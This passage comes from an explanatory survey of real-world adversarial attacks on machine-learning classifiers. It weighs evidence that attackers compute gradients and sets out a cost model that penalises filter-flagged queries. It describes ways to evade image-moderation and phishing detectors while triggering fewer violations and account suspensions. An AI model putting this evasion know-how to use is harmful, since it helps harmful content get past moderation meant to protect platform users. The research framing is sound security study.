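The search of the AI Incident Database, which found nothing, is weaker evidence than the phishing pages, because few deliberate attacks of any kind were on record. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) found that in September 2022 the database had only four incidents tagged as deliberate or expected. A separate list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation, had 15 case studies of attacks on AI.

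An attack appears in such a list only if someone notices the wrong answer, suspects an attack, investigates it and publishes the result. The error caused by a successful adversarial image looks like an ordinary mistake by the model, and a transferred attack leaves no record of earlier queries. Few companies were equipped to investigate. Of the 28 organisations interviewed for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

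If attackers had carried out 1,000 gradient-based attacks, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in a public report, there would still be a 37% chance of finding no reports (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Finding none therefore makes very frequent attacks less likely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate number.

The company survey in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) found that evasion attacks and the poisoning of training data occur in practice, although less often than conventional security incidents. The finding covers attacks on machine learning in general, so some of the evasion attacks could have been as simple as the tricks on the phishing pages.

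Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out that real attackers compute gradients, and they call for forensic methods that could detect it. Their economic argument, however, does not depend on incident reports. An attacker who can get past a detector with an old trick has no reason to develop an optimised attack. By the same reasoning, attackers might turn to optimisation if defenders blocked the old tricks.

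An attacker who avoids gradients could still use optimisation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could replace the gradient in the paper's method with randomly chosen changes and keep the best of them. Square Attack and the Boundary Attack work in much the same way on images, so evidence that attackers don't compute gradients wouldn't rule out a systematic search.

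More recent work has not produced a documented case. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. The paper covers only systems that monitor network traffic, and it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this point instead of a new search for incidents.

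Newer data on real attackers come mainly from phishing. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. The study included only messages that recipients noticed and reported, so the most convincing ones are probably missing. The 9,000 pages had almost the reverse problem, because they left out whatever the machine had confidently accepted.

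### The price of a flagged query

If attackers choose the working method that takes the fewest resources, researchers need a realistic way to measure those resources. Most tests in earlier sections count all queries equally, which suits a service that charges a fixed fee per image but not a filter that suspends accounts.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed a different measure:

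cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged.

Here c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of one that the filter labels as bad. The filter flags a query for its own content, whereas Blacklight compares it with earlier queries. Based on the upload limits and published penalties of Facebook and Twitter, a flagged query costs an estimated 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

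Existing label-only attacks do badly by this measure. The researchers attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and counted a query as flagged if the model still gave the picture the label the attacker wanted to avoid. The table gives the median number of queries to reach an ℓ₂ distance of 10 or an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255.

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Attack, ℓ₂ | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
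| HopSkipJump, ℓ₂ | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump, ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS, ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 | 74% |

Meta's rules at the time restricted an account for one day after seven violations. If an attacker abandoned each account at that point, the ℓ₂ version of HopSkipJump would require 137 accounts per picture.

Much of the waste comes from binary search, which many of these attacks use to find the decision boundary. Each test halves the remaining range, but about half of the tests land on the flagged side. The attacker can instead start on the harmless side and move toward the original picture in small steps, stopping at the first flagged query. A compromise is to take large steps until the first flagged query, then go back one step and continue with small ones.

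The same problem appears in a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, using as few eggs as possible. The table gives approximate costs for finding a boundary to within a thousandth of the distance, with c₀ set to 1. For the two stepwise searches, it gives the worst-case cost.

| Search | Queries | Flagged | Cost if c_flagged = 10 | Cost if c_flagged = 1,000 | Cost if c_flagged = 10,000 |
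| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | 10 | 5 | 60 | 5,010 | 50,010 |
| Large steps, then small | 64 | 2 | 84 | 2,064 | 20,064 |
| Small steps only | 1,000 | 1 | 1,010 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

Binary search has the lowest weighted query count when each flagged query counts as ten ordinary ones, and by far the highest when each counts as a thousand.

Stepwise search helps some attacks more than others. RayS spends most of its queries measuring distances, and the modified version needed about half as many flagged queries to reach 8/255. HopSkipJump mostly tests random moves from the boundary, and the filter flags about half of them whatever the attacker does. Replacing these tests with distance measurements reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied total queries by at least 350.

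Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a commercial filter for sexual images, using 200 pictures from ImageNet. To reach a median change of 32/255, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the modified version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Ordinary RayS was therefore better by the usual measure, total queries, but it caused more than twice as many violations. At seven violations per account, ordinary RayS would need 25 accounts and the modified version 12.

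These estimates of the number of accounts needed are rough because they combine test results from one company's filter with another company's penalties. The tested filter charged the same for every query and suspended nobody. An attacker could also use fewer accounts by waiting out a one-day restriction.

The changes were also twice the usual 16/255 and noticeable, partly because the service accepted only 8-bit images. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco et al., 2025) lists three practical hurdles for an altered image: compression, automatic detection and human inspection. An image with a visible pattern might pass the filter but still be rejected by a moderator.

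Query counts also leave out the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal whose pages stay online only briefly might prefer the faster method.

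Some systems also give attackers little information. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, in which the early layers block large-scale activity such as repeated queries, and few events reach the layer where deep learning is most useful. The final decision combines several layers and is not immediate, so an attacker may not know which change caused the decision.

A transfer attack avoids most of these flagged queries. If only 10% of transferred images got through, an attacker with many suitable pictures could expect about nine rejections for each success, compared with the 79 flagged queries above. An attacker who needs one particular picture to get through can't switch to another, and may still need a query-based attack.
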